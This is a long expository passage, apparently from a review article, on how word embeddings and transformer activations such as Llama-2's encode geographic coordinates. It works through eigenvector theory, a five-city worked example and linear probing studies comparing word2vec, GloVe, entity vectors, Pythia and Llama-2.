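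If v₁, v₂ and so on are the eigenvectors in order of eigenvalue, then the best vector for word i with d numbers is

w_i = ( √λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i) )

Training may rotate this solution, but rotation does not affect cosines or linear probes. The first entry is the word's score on the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. Word vectors therefore contain latitude exactly when some combination of the table's main eigenvectors varies with latitude.

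When word2vec was trained on Wikipedia, the words closest to its first component were personal names such as *jones* and *scott*, those closest to the second were words such as *government* and *council*, and those closest to the third were geographic words such as *adjacent*, *located*, *bay* and *road*. The third component picks out the vocabulary used to describe places but doesn't order the places on a map. To see how places are arranged relative to one another, researchers take only the vectors for place names, subtract their average (centring) and compute the components of what remains.

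### Five cities on a line

In 2026, Karkada and colleagues worked out what these components look like under one assumption about the text, which they call translation symmetry:

P_ij = P_i P_j × C(distance between i and j)

Two places co-occur more or less often than chance by a factor C that depends only on the distance d between them, not on which places they are or where they are on the map. The gravity model is a special case in which C is proportional to 1/d^β.

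Suppose that five cities lie on a straight road at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and that their entry in the table halves with each step, so M_ij = 2^−|i−j|:

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−2** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| **−1** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| **0** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **1** | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **2** | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

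The table contains no positions and has no left or right. After centring, its four components are as follows, each scaled so that its largest number is 1:

| Component | Eigenvalue | City at −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | R² for position, using components up to this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | −1 | −0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.77 | −0.27 | −1 | −0.27 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
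| 3 | 0.46 | 0.78 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.78 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.85 | 1 | −0.85 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The top one is easy to check. For the city at −2, the weighted sum is −1 − 0.39 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.06 = −1.23, which is 1.23 times the city's own number, −1. Each of the other cities' sums is also 1.23 times that city's number.

The top component puts the cities in the right order. Linear regression of position on this component multiplies it by 1.73, which gives −1.73, −1.35, 0, 1.35 and 1.73. The squared errors add up to 0.39, against a total variation of 10, so R² is 0.96. The second component has the same values on both sides of the centre, so it measures how far a city is from the middle and adds nothing to the fit. Subtracting 0.35 times the third component gives the exact positions, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

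A table of closeness has turned into a line of positions, although which end is positive is arbitrary.

### Why the patterns are waves

The four components go from smooth to jagged. The first changes sign once along the road, the second twice, the third three times and the fourth at every step. This pattern follows from the symmetry. The argument is simplest for evenly spaced places on a ring, where every place has the same surroundings.

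Give place i the number cos(ki), where k sets how fast the wave oscillates. Applying the table sums over the other places at every offset a:

Σ C(|a|) cos(k(i + a)) = cos(ki) × Σ C(|a|) cos(ka)

Expanding the left side also produces terms in sin(ka), but these cancel because places a steps to the left and a steps to the right have the same entry. The wave is only multiplied by the factor on the right, so it is an eigenvector with that factor as its eigenvalue. The same holds for sine waves, and for waves running in any direction on a regular grid in a plane. Karkada and colleagues prove this for any function C of distance, provided the map wraps around at its edges.

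The formula also shows why slow waves usually come first. In a slow wave, nearby places have almost the same value, so the large entries for nearby places add up. In a fast wave, neighbours have opposite values and cancel. If C falls off exponentially over a distance σ, on a map rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the eigenvalue tends to

2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

as the places become densely packed. This always gets smaller as k grows.

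Real regions have edges, and for a line with two ends and exponential decline, Karkada and colleagues prove that the components are still sine and cosine waves with slightly different wavelengths. The slowest wave makes between half a cycle and one full cycle from end to end, so it rises across most of the line and turns back before the ends. In the five-city example, the outermost cities lie just past the peak of the wave, so their scores (1 and 0.78) are closer together than they should be. Their simulations of square grids reproduced the centre accurately but distorted the edges.

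*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to a sphere, which has no edges. The components there are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a globe. The three that vary most slowly are the x, y and z coordinates of each point, which Konkol and colleagues trained their regression to predict. If places were spread evenly over the Earth and co-occurred according to distance alone, the top three components would normally form a globe.

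Storan and colleagues tested this on the night sky, using star and constellation names in four astronomy books with 131,000 words in total. The median cosine between an object's recovered direction and its true one was 0.68, an error of about 47 degrees. The map is rough, but word vectors are usually trained on far more text. They did not test cities, which are confined to land and cluster in a few regions.

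### How fast the decoding error shrinks

Since the top components are slow waves, a linear probe can add them up to approximate a coordinate. Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the error when the probe uses only the top r components:

ε² ≤ (6/π²) / ( (r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2 )

Here ε² is the share of the variance that the probe misses, or 1 − R². D is the number of dimensions, which is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. V is 2 for a timeline and π for a map. For large r, the limit shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D), which is 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map.

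| Components used (r) | Variance missed on a line, at most | Variance missed on a map, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12% | 52% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 400 | 0.3% | 5.7% |

Maps need more components because most waves on a plane run diagonally. The proof shows that only waves running exactly east–west help predict longitude, and only those running exactly north–south help predict latitude. The diagonal waves are among the top components but don't improve the prediction, so halving the error takes about four times as many components.

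The formula gives an upper limit for a map that wraps around. On such a map, a coordinate has to jump from its highest value to its lowest somewhere, as longitude does at 180°, and smooth waves fit a jump badly. On a long ring, one pair of slow waves explains 61% of the variance in position, whereas a single component explained 96% on the five-city road. For a region with edges, the formula probably underestimates how well the waves fit position.

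The theory is far too optimistic for real text. It guarantees an R² of at least 0.93 with 300 components on a map. Barenholtz fitted a ridge probe to 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 33,500 places around the world and got an R² on held-out places of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Part of the gap comes from averaging the vectors of multi-word names, but the theory also assumes that only distance affects how often places co-occur. In real vectors, the top components also reflect fame, language and politics, which leaves less room for distance.

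### Forty-eight states

Karkada and colleagues compared the theory with one real map, the 48 contiguous states of the US. The states are irregularly spaced, so the formulas for waves don't apply. They instead built a table in which each entry depends only on the distance between the centres of two states:

M_ij = 10 × e^(−d/20)

with d in degrees, adjusted for the narrower spacing of longitudes. They chose the 10 and the 20 by eye, and say that the patterns hardly depend on them. A computer then found the eigenvectors.

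They set these beside the top components of three sets of vectors:

- word vectors that they trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia
- EmbeddingGemma, a Google model with 308 million parameters that turns a text into a single vector
- activations from Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters

The two Google models received the sentence "The location of the US state x", with the name of a state in place of x.

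In all three, the top components vary slowly across the country, much like those computed from distance alone. For Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues left out the first component, which was high for states whose names have two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, so the largest source of variation among states was spelling. The similarities between state vectors also contained signals unrelated to location, although geography dominated.

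This is encouraging but not a strict test, because it compares coloured maps without a correlation or any other score. The theoretical table is also not a measurement of how often states co-occur. If writers grouped states by region, such as New England or the Deep South, their text would also produce patterns that vary slowly across the map, even if distance made no difference within a region. Comparing forty-eight points by eye can hardly distinguish an effect of distance from an effect of regional grouping.

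### Deleting the months

A sharper experiment used the calendar. The months lie on a ring, so under the theory their top two components should form a circle. They do, in both word vectors and Gemma's activations. Karkada and colleagues then set every month-to-month entry in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if the months appeared together exactly as often as expected by chance. This removed all direct evidence that January is closer to February than to July. They computed new vectors of 1,000 numbers each for the 25,000 most common words, leaving *May* out of the analysis because of its other meaning.

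The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the entries the researchers had deleted.

The information about the months' order came from the rest of the vocabulary. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, while *beach* occurs more often near *August*. A table with only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words still produced a circle. Using the words *one* to *seventeen*, which have no season, did not put the months in order. As more non-month words were added, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of their number.

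Karkada and colleagues explain this with a model in which every seasonal word has a favourite time of year t_i and becomes more common near it:

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at zero. It follows that any two seasonal words co-occur according to the gap between their favourite times. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words. Deleting the months changes only 144 entries however many such words there are, so with enough of them it barely affects the top components. They relate this to a 2020 finding that analogies like *king* and *queen* survive the removal of every sentence containing both words of a pair.

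The five-city example shows how this could work for places. Add five invented regional words, one at each city's position, such as the names of local rivers. Let cities and words, and words and words, have the entry 2^−distance as before, and set all 25 entries between cities to zero. The pattern (−1, −0.78, 0, 0.78, 1) for the cities, with 1.62 times the same numbers for the words, is an eigenvector of the new table:

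- each city now gets its weighted sum only from the words, which is 1.62 × 1.23 = 1.99 times its own number
- each word gets 1.23 from the cities and 1.99 from the words, which adds up to 3.22, or 1.99 × 1.62

In the best vectors, two neighbouring cities have a dot product of 0.22 instead of the deleted 0.5. The dot products of all other pairs of cities shrink in the same proportion, so the cities' components keep exactly the same shape. Each city's vector has to match the words used around that city, and those words are nearly the same for neighbouring cities.

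This is compatible with the failures Avery and colleagues reported, because their artificial text had no words that could serve the same role as *ski* or the river names. Karkada and colleagues expect their argument to also apply to geography.

But they deleted co-occurrences between month names, not place names, and places are a harder case. There are only twelve month names and a very large vocabulary of other seasonal words. There are tens of thousands of place names, and many of the words that reveal where a city is, such as the names of its state, country and neighbouring towns, are place names themselves. Deleting all co-occurrences between place names would therefore remove much of the geographic evidence along with the direct links. The proof covers only deletions that are small relative to the vocabulary that shares the signal.

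The closest thing to such a test on places is an experiment by Barenholtz, who removed information from the finished GloVe vectors instead of from the counts. For each category of words, he found the main directions in which its vectors vary, usually about 20 of the 300, deleted them from the vector of every place, and retrained the probe. Deleting the directions for country names had the largest effect, reducing accuracy on latitude about three times as much as deleting those for random words matched for frequency and other properties. Words for climate and for regions and continents also had a larger effect on latitude than random words. Words for cardinal directions, economic terms and cultural words did not, so the probe does not seem to depend on the kind of direction words that Gatti and colleagues used.

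Each removal reduced the coordinate signal only slightly, which fits the idea that many kinds of word carry the same geographic signal. But this is weaker evidence than deleting words from the counts would give, because country names had already influenced the place vectors before he removed anything.

### Where the proofs stop

The proofs cover word-vector models on regular arrangements of places, and even there they rely on simplifications that real text doesn't satisfy. The basic version requires the table to have no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues give a version of the assumption that allows for this. With that version, their formulas match the wavelengths and relative sizes of the components for months and years, but usually not the absolute sizes.

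They checked the symmetry only on months and years. It holds well for months: in a smaller Wikipedia sample, Storan and colleagues found that the average co-occurrence for each gap between months accounts for 87% of the variation among individual pairs. It holds less well for years, because Wikipedia's many articles about the two world wars cause visible kinks in the curve. For places, the support comes from the gravity studies, where distance often has a weak influence compared with population and government. Paris, Washington and Jerusalem probably distort a map of places much as 1914 and 1939 distort the timeline.

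There is no proof for transformers, because the theory describes models that learn only from pairs of words, while a language model learns from whole passages. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies which found that transformers learn pairwise statistics early in training and more complex ones later, so it is plausible that the later learning builds on the same waves. The circles and slow patterns in Gemma are consistent with this.

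Gemma's activations can also change with context, which fixed vectors cannot do. When the researchers entered only the name of a month, *May* was out of place on the circle in every layer. When they wrote "The month of the year is" before the name, the distortion faded from layer to layer as the model used the context. A theory based on pairwise counts does not explain this correction, and Karkada and colleagues list this gap among the limits of their work.

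## What did the first probes of transformers add to the earlier findings?

From 2021, researchers tried to predict the coordinates of places from transformer activations, as Gupta, Konkol and their colleagues had done from word vectors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, an early study by Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, also ran the same tests on word2vec, so its results for transformers and word vectors can be compared directly.

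### Five transformers and word2vec

Liétard and colleagues asked whether language models contain the layout of the world or only local facts, such as that a bridge connects Copenhagen and Malmö. They used 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants, and 249 countries and territories, each located at its centre. They tested two sizes of BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They also tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model that processes text from left to right, as Llama-2 does.

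They put each name into simple sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged the activations over the last four layers and over the tokens of the name. Averaging over tokens probably hurt GPT-2's results, because its activations for the *New* in *New Orleans* cannot reflect which city it is. BERT and RoBERTa don't have this problem.

They fitted two probes to 80% of the places and tested them on the rest. One was Lasso, a linear regression that resembles ridge but sets many of its weights to exactly zero. The other was a small neural network with one layer of 100 units. They also refitted each probe ten times with the coordinates shuffled among the places, to see how it performed when there was nothing to find. These are the average errors with the true coordinates, in kilometres:

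| Vectors | Cities, Lasso | Cities, neural network | Countries, Lasso | Countries, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 3,447 | 2,612 | 4,379 | 3,738 |
| BERT | 3,780 | 4,195 | 4,944 | 4,950 |
| BERT large | 3,077 | 3,315 | 4,488 | 3,603 |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 4,278 | 5,036 | 5,522 |
| RoBERTa large | 3,686 | 3,876 | 4,433 | 4,764 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 | 5,658 | 5,111 |

Shuffling the coordinates raised the errors for cities to between about 6,900 and 8,100 km, so all the vectors contain information about location. But word2vec has the lowest error in two of the four columns and BERT large in the other two. Liétard and colleagues conclude that models that use context were not significantly better than word2vec.

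Neither model had a clear advantage in this comparison. BERT trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, while the word2vec vectors came from roughly 30 times as much text, all of it news. But BERT's vectors are much longer (768 or 1,024 numbers, against 300), and the sentences showed that each name was a place.

The errors are also surprisingly large. Konkol and colleagues got an average error of 1,985 km from word2vec with only 124 training cities. Liétard and colleagues trained on about 2,800 cities, but their lowest average error with word2vec was 2,612 km. Their list includes many more obscure cities, which probably explains some of the difference. They also predicted latitude and longitude directly, without Konkol's conversion to points on a sphere, and deliberately tuned the probes very little. Their test may therefore understate the geographic information they call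 "limited".

### Borders, populations and cosines

To test borders, Liétard and colleagues trained a neural network to say whether two countries were neighbours, given their vectors. It was right 85% of the time with word2vec, 87% with BERT large and 81% with GPT-2, against about 50% with shuffled labels. The task may be easy, though. If most of the pairs that don't share a border are far apart, such as France and Fiji, knowing each country's continent is nearly enough. Liétard and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that testing only local relations is insufficient.

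The results for population were mixed. With the neural network, all five transformers beat word2vec on the populations of cities, but word2vec beat all five with Lasso. For countries, Lasso on word2vec did worse than it did with shuffled population figures.

For their last comparison, which needed no training, Liétard and colleagues computed the cosine for every pair of cities and averaged it separately for pairs in the same country and pairs in different countries. The averages were 0.51 and 0.24 for word2vec, 0.77 and 0.65 for BERT large, and 0.90 and 0.89 for GPT-2. The gap is largest for word2vec, but the small gap for GPT-2 does not mean that it has almost no information about countries. Vectors in the upper layers of transformers tend to point in similar directions whatever the word, which raises every cosine, and a probe can ignore a component that all the vectors share.

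Their other main finding was that bigger models did better. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the small ones in all eight coordinate comparisons, reducing the error by between 9% and 27%. From this they suggested that models can learn geography from more complex patterns of co-occurrence than word2vec uses. But they compared only two pairs of models, and the larger model in each pair also gave the probe a longer vector.

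### Forty thousand places in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark followed this up two years later with much larger models and many more places. They released *Language Models Represent Space and Time* in October 2023 and published it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They collected three sets of places:

- 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years
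- 29,997 places in the contiguous United States, including counties, colleges and postal codes
- 19,838 places in New York City, including schools, churches and public housing

(Three further datasets, of historical figures, artworks and headlines, tested the same idea for dates.)

About a quarter of the world names came with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged these to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state. But the model still processes the word *Iowa* before it reaches the last token, and that word alone is enough to locate the place fairly well.

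They fitted a ridge regression to the activations at the last token of each name, separately for every layer. R² on held-out places rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. These are the values 60% of the way up the stack:

| Places | Linear, 7 billion parameters | Linear, 13 billion | Linear, 70 billion | Neural network, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
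| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

The neural network barely improved on the linear probe, which suggests that a weighted sum of the activations can recover whatever geographic information they hold. In Liétard and colleagues' test of word vectors, by contrast, the neural network cut word2vec's error for cities by about a quarter.

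The New York result is much weaker, with a linear probe on the largest model explaining only about a third of the variance. Word vectors also gave a far weaker signal for underground stations within a city than for capitals. Gurnee and Tegmark expected the weak New York result because most of the places are obscure, and they note that the largest model gained the most here.

They also varied the text before the name. Asking for the latitude and longitude made little difference, but putting ten random tokens there lowered R² noticeably.

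### Leaving out a whole country

To check whether their probes relied on country signals alone, Gurnee and Tegmark trained them without any places from one country, then used them to predict where those places were. They did the same for American states and for the boroughs of New York.

They scored these tests by proximity error, the share of all predictions that fall closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place does. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.5 for random ones. It adjusts for how crowded an area is, because an error of 500 km matters more on the American East Coast than in Siberia. These are the results for the largest model:

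| What was left out of the training data | Error with a normal split | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|
| One country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| One American state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| One New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| One type of place, worldwide | 0.113 | 0.147 |

When a country is left out of the probe's training data, the error for that country more than doubles but stays far below chance. In Gurnee and Tegmark's plots, the left-out country usually lies in the right direction from the average of the training places, but not in the right position. They interpret this as "weak evidence" that the model has its own arrangement of places and that the probe memorises how to convert it to latitude and longitude. For New York the error is close to chance, so the test gives little support for a map of the city.

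Leaving out a whole country was a harder test than any in the word-vector studies, but the neighbouring countries stayed in the training data. If the activations mark a place as French-speaking, Western European and Alpine, a probe trained on France, Austria and Italy but not Switzerland would still place Geneva in roughly the right part of Europe. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that a hierarchy of such signals, at levels other than the country, could explain their result. Leaving out a whole continent would have been more informative.

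In the last row of the table, a probe trained without places of one type, such as natural landmarks, still located them fairly well. The model therefore probably does not store the latitudes of cities and lakes in unrelated directions.

Gurnee and Tegmark also limited the probe to the directions in which the activations vary most. With only a few of these directions, the predictions put places in roughly the right order, but R² reached a similar level only with many more. They see this gap as further evidence that the model represents space explicitly. But the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts something similar for word vectors. In the five-city example, the top component gave the right order but not the exact positions.

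### Neurons that track location

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons, which take a weighted sum of the activations and write an output back to them. They picked out neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some whose weighted sums closely followed the true locations of both cities and natural landmarks. The neurons' weights come only from training on text, and Gurnee and Tegmark call their existence "very strong evidence" that the model has learned these features and uses them.

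Using a probe trained on coordinates to choose a few neurons out of several hundred thousand creates a selection effect. With nearly 40,000 places, chance alone could not produce a close match. But a neuron that responds to Europe, or to the tropics, would also correlate with longitude or latitude.

An experiment in the appendix of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper makes this explanation more plausible. They set one neuron at a time to zero in the smallest Llama-2 while it processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten passages where its next-token predictions worsened most. For one "space neuron", all ten were about climate, mostly climatologists' codes for tropical regions. For another, the correct next word was *Europe* in five of the ten, including a sentence about Mount Etna. Barenholtz found that climate and region words also carry some of the latitude signal in GloVe vectors.

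The experiment shows that these neurons affect the model's output in some contexts. None of the studies of word vectors had anything comparable, because a word vector is only a list of numbers, with no later computation to interfere with. But the experiment is better evidence that the model uses climate and region than that it uses coordinates. In a more direct test, Gurnee and Tegmark set a neuron to chosen values and the model's predictions changed, but this was a neuron for time, and the model was predicting the decade of a song, film or book. They also mention that the models had trouble with basic questions about spatial relations unless they reasoned in several steps, which made it hard to test whether the models use the map.

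### "Literal world models"

Gurnee and Tegmark opened the first version of their paper by asking whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or a coherent model of the process that produced the data. They concluded that their results support the view that models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". They added that predicting the next token is enough to learn a literal map of the world, given enough data and a large enough model.

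A revision toned this down to "preliminary evidence" and to the claim that models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", and added that a representation of space and time is not in itself a causal world model. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) quotes later wording in which the alternative to superficial statistics is "a set of more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world". The contrast with statistics remained throughout, but what it means when word vectors also contain geography is disputed.

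In the first version of their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark named the studies by Konkol and colleagues and by Liétard and colleagues as the closest to their own, and presented their results as confirming that larger models encode more geographic information. In the revision, they added a paragraph on the earlier word-vector research, including work by Louwerse and Zwaan and by Gupta and colleagues, but discounted it on the grounds that it covered only "a few hundred well known cities" and found "fairly weak correlations".

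This is a fair description of the maps drawn from newspapers, which covered 50 cities. It is less fair to Gupta and colleagues, who had 1,645 cities and a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and true distances, and it does not apply to Liétard and colleagues, who had 3,527 cities. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that Liétard and colleagues' largest model had only 345 million parameters. They describe it as 500 times smaller than the largest Llama-2, though the ratio is about 200, and suggest that its size is probably why the study found only limited information.

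Size is at most part of the explanation, since word2vec, with 300 numbers per word, did about as well as the best transformer in that study. Gurnee and Tegmark reported much higher R² values than the older results would lead one to expect, but they changed the models, the places, the probe and the choice of token all at once. They did not test word vectors on their own places, so we cannot tell from their paper how much of the 0.91 requires a transformer.

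### Small models and missing baselines

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, tested model size as an explanation by running nearly the same world dataset through about ten families of models, including GPT-2, BERT and Llama-2. Accuracy rose steadily with size in every family, and even very small models produced recognisable maps of the world, so the 2021 models had not fallen short of a size threshold. Architecture or training also mattered, since BERT large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times its size.

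Godey and colleagues also checked whether larger models do better only because their vectors are longer. They joined each vector to a copy of itself, and accuracy fell slightly. This doesn't settle the question, because a copy gives the probe no new numbers to combine, whereas a larger model's longer vector does. Errors were somewhat smaller for places in countries that the training text names more often, but they were unrelated to a place's population. The study did not include a word-vector baseline, which would have helped to separate what the text contains from what the models add.

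The Google researcher Sebastian Ruder had asked for this kind of comparison soon after Gurnee and Tegmark's paper appeared. In his newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Ruder (2023) called the result unsurprising in light of earlier models and argued that such studies should take baselines from prior work. His main example from word2vec was the analogy between countries and capitals, which is weak support for a map. A reader replied that the idea went back further, to Louwerse and Zwaan's 2009 paper.

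Later probing papers have mostly cited the word-vector results without repeating them. Decoupes and Guille, in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (2026), credit Louwerse and Zwaan with showing that co-occurrence reveals which places are close together. They then fit regressions to Llama, Mistral and Qwen models for the 1,000 largest French municipalities, training on 100 and testing on 900. This would have been an especially good dataset for a comparison with word vectors, because recognising the country does not help when every place is in France. The regressions were much better when the prompt asked where the city is, or for its coordinates, than when it gave only the name, although Gurnee and Tegmark had found little difference. A fixed word vector cannot benefit from a prompt in this way.

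Feuerstein and colleagues cite the "limited" finding of 2021 and the older word-vector studies, but they list only commercial models that turn whole texts into vectors, not word2vec or GloVe. They take pairs of examples from opposite ends of a dimension, subtract one vector from the other and rank places along the resulting axis. Gatti and colleagues did something very similar in 2022 with fixed fastText vectors and the words for north, south, east and west, although Feuerstein and colleagues believe they are the first to apply this kind of scoring to geography.

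Two studies from 2026 compare word vectors with the vectors inside transformers. Karkada and colleagues found similar map-like patterns in word vectors and in Gemma, though they judged the maps by eye. Barenholtz tested word vectors on the places Gurnee and Tegmark had used, a baseline they had left out, and found that these vectors recover much of the coordinate signal.

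## How much better do transformers do on the same places?

Barenholtz took the 39,585 world places that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, kept their split into training and test places, and fitted the same kind of ridge probe to word vectors and to the activations of two transformers. An earlier version of his paper also analysed a separate set of 272 cities, but the current one, from October 2026, drops that analysis. (It also covers historical figures, where fixed vectors for individual people predict the year of death about as well as Llama-2 does.)

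He used word vectors from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, and represented each place by the average of the vectors of the words in its name. A name counted as covered if at least one of its words had a vector, so a lake with an unfamiliar name may be represented only by the vector for *lake*. Even by this generous rule, GloVe covered only 85% of the places and fastText 92%.

The transformers were Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, and Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on about a seventh as much text. For each model, he chose the best layer using only the training places. His probe on Llama-2-7B scored 0.87 over all the test places, closely reproducing the published 0.88.

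These are the scores on the 6,690 test places that GloVe covers:

| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| word2vec, averaged over the name | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B, input vectors averaged over the name | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-2.8B, best layer | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, input vectors averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer | 0.88 | 0.88 |

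FastText did best of the three sets of word vectors, scoring 0.59 for both coordinates, though it covers a slightly different set of places.

The transformers do much better than the word vectors. Barenholtz resampled whole countries to get a margin of error for each gap in performance, and none of the margins includes zero. But word vectors still account for about half the variance in the coordinates of thousands of places, many of them obscure, so Gurnee and Tegmark's objection that the earlier studies covered only well-known cities doesn't apply here.

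### What the layers add

The transformer's larger number of dimensions explains very little of the gap. When Barenholtz reduced Llama-2-7B's activations to the 300 directions in which they vary most, the same number of dimensions as the word vectors, R² fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and to 0.87 for longitude.

The fact that names break into several tokens doesn't explain much of the improvement either. At the bottom of Llama-2's stack, the vector for a name's last token gives an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, about the same as the word vectors. Averaging the input vectors of all the name's tokens raises the scores only to 0.53 and 0.60, as in the table. The remaining improvement of roughly 0.3 must come from what the layers compute.

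An average of word vectors can't identify which place a name refers to. For *Lake Victoria*, it mixes the vector for *lake* with a vector for *Victoria* that reflects a queen, an Australian state and a Canadian city. A transformer can combine the two words, recognise the African lake and use information about it from its training text. Barenholtz tested how much of the gap this explains by giving the word-vector method the correct place.

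### One vector for each place

The tool Wikipedia2Vec trains vectors for words and Wikipedia articles together, using a version of word2vec. An article's vector, called an entity vector, comes partly from the words around links to that article. Memphis in Tennessee and Memphis in Egypt therefore have separate vectors. Like word vectors, entity vectors are fixed lists of 300 numbers.

Entity vectors exist for 89% of the places. Barenholtz compared all the methods on the 5,984 test places that have one:

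| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3,038 |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 |

Entity vectors match Pythia on R² (difference 0.00, margin of error −0.09 to 0.05) and score 0.11 below Llama-2. The fairest way to measure what identifying the place adds is to compare entity vectors with Wikipedia2Vec's word vectors, which come from the same tool and text. Entity vectors score 0.18 higher for latitude and 0.13 higher for longitude, which closes between half and two-thirds of the gap between the word vectors and Llama-2.

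The entity vectors have almost the same R² as Pythia but larger errors in kilometres. Their typical error is about the distance from Paris to Moscow, while Pythia's is a little more than the distance from Paris to Rome.

This is possible because R² depends on the sum of squared errors, so a few very large mistakes can outweigh many small ones. Suppose one probe misses the latitude of each of 100 places by 10 degrees, so its squared errors add up to 10,000. Another probe misses 96 places by 2 degrees and the other 4 by 49 degrees, for a total of 9,988. The two have practically the same R², but the median error is about 1,100 km for the first probe and 220 km for the second.

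Pythia is more like the second probe. It places most locations fairly well and gets some badly wrong, probably including those whose names it does not recognise or confuses with other places. Entity vectors cannot confuse two places with the same name, but they locate most places only roughly. Barenholtz describes their map as a blurred version of Llama-2's. Pythia's activations and the entity vectors look equally good on R² alone, but Pythia looks twice as good on median error alone.

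### Knowing the country

The high R² values are also weak evidence that a probe can order places within a country. Take two Norwegian towns at latitudes 60 and 62 and two Kenyan towns at 0 and 2. The squared distances from their average latitude, 31, add up to 3,604. A predictor that gives both Norwegian towns 61 and both Kenyan towns 1 has a total squared error of 4, so its R² is 0.999. A probe that swaps the latitudes of the two towns in each country has a total squared error of 16 and still has an R² of 0.996.

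The real dataset resembles this example. Barenholtz found that 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude lies between countries, because most countries are small compared with the distances between them. The country-mean predictor, which is given each place's true country, therefore scores 0.96 and 0.97, higher than either transformer.

He then computed each method's within-country correlation, along with the same measure for continents. Each cell gives latitude first and longitude second:

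| Vectors | R², worldwide | r within continents | r within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| word2vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country-mean predictor | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.82 | – |

Much of GloVe's worldwide score comes from putting places on the right continent, since its correlations within continents are low. Llama-2 orders places within continents far better, but the country-mean predictor does even better. Most of Llama-2's advantage within continents could therefore come from encoding which country a place is in.

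Within countries, all the correlations are low. Llama-2's correlation of 0.35 for latitude explains about 12% of the variance, and its 0.23 for longitude explains about 5%. GloVe's correlations explain less than 1% for each. On the places that have an entity vector, the entity vectors reach 0.25 for latitude and 0.11 for longitude, close to Pythia's 0.21 and 0.13.

Llama-2's advantage within countries is still reliable, because the margins of error exclude zero. It is also large relative to the word vectors, which can barely order places within a country under this probe. The correlation pools all the countries, so it depends most on large ones such as Canada, Russia and the United States, where places can be thousands of kilometres apart. A low pooled value therefore doesn't mean that Llama-2 orders places equally badly in every country.

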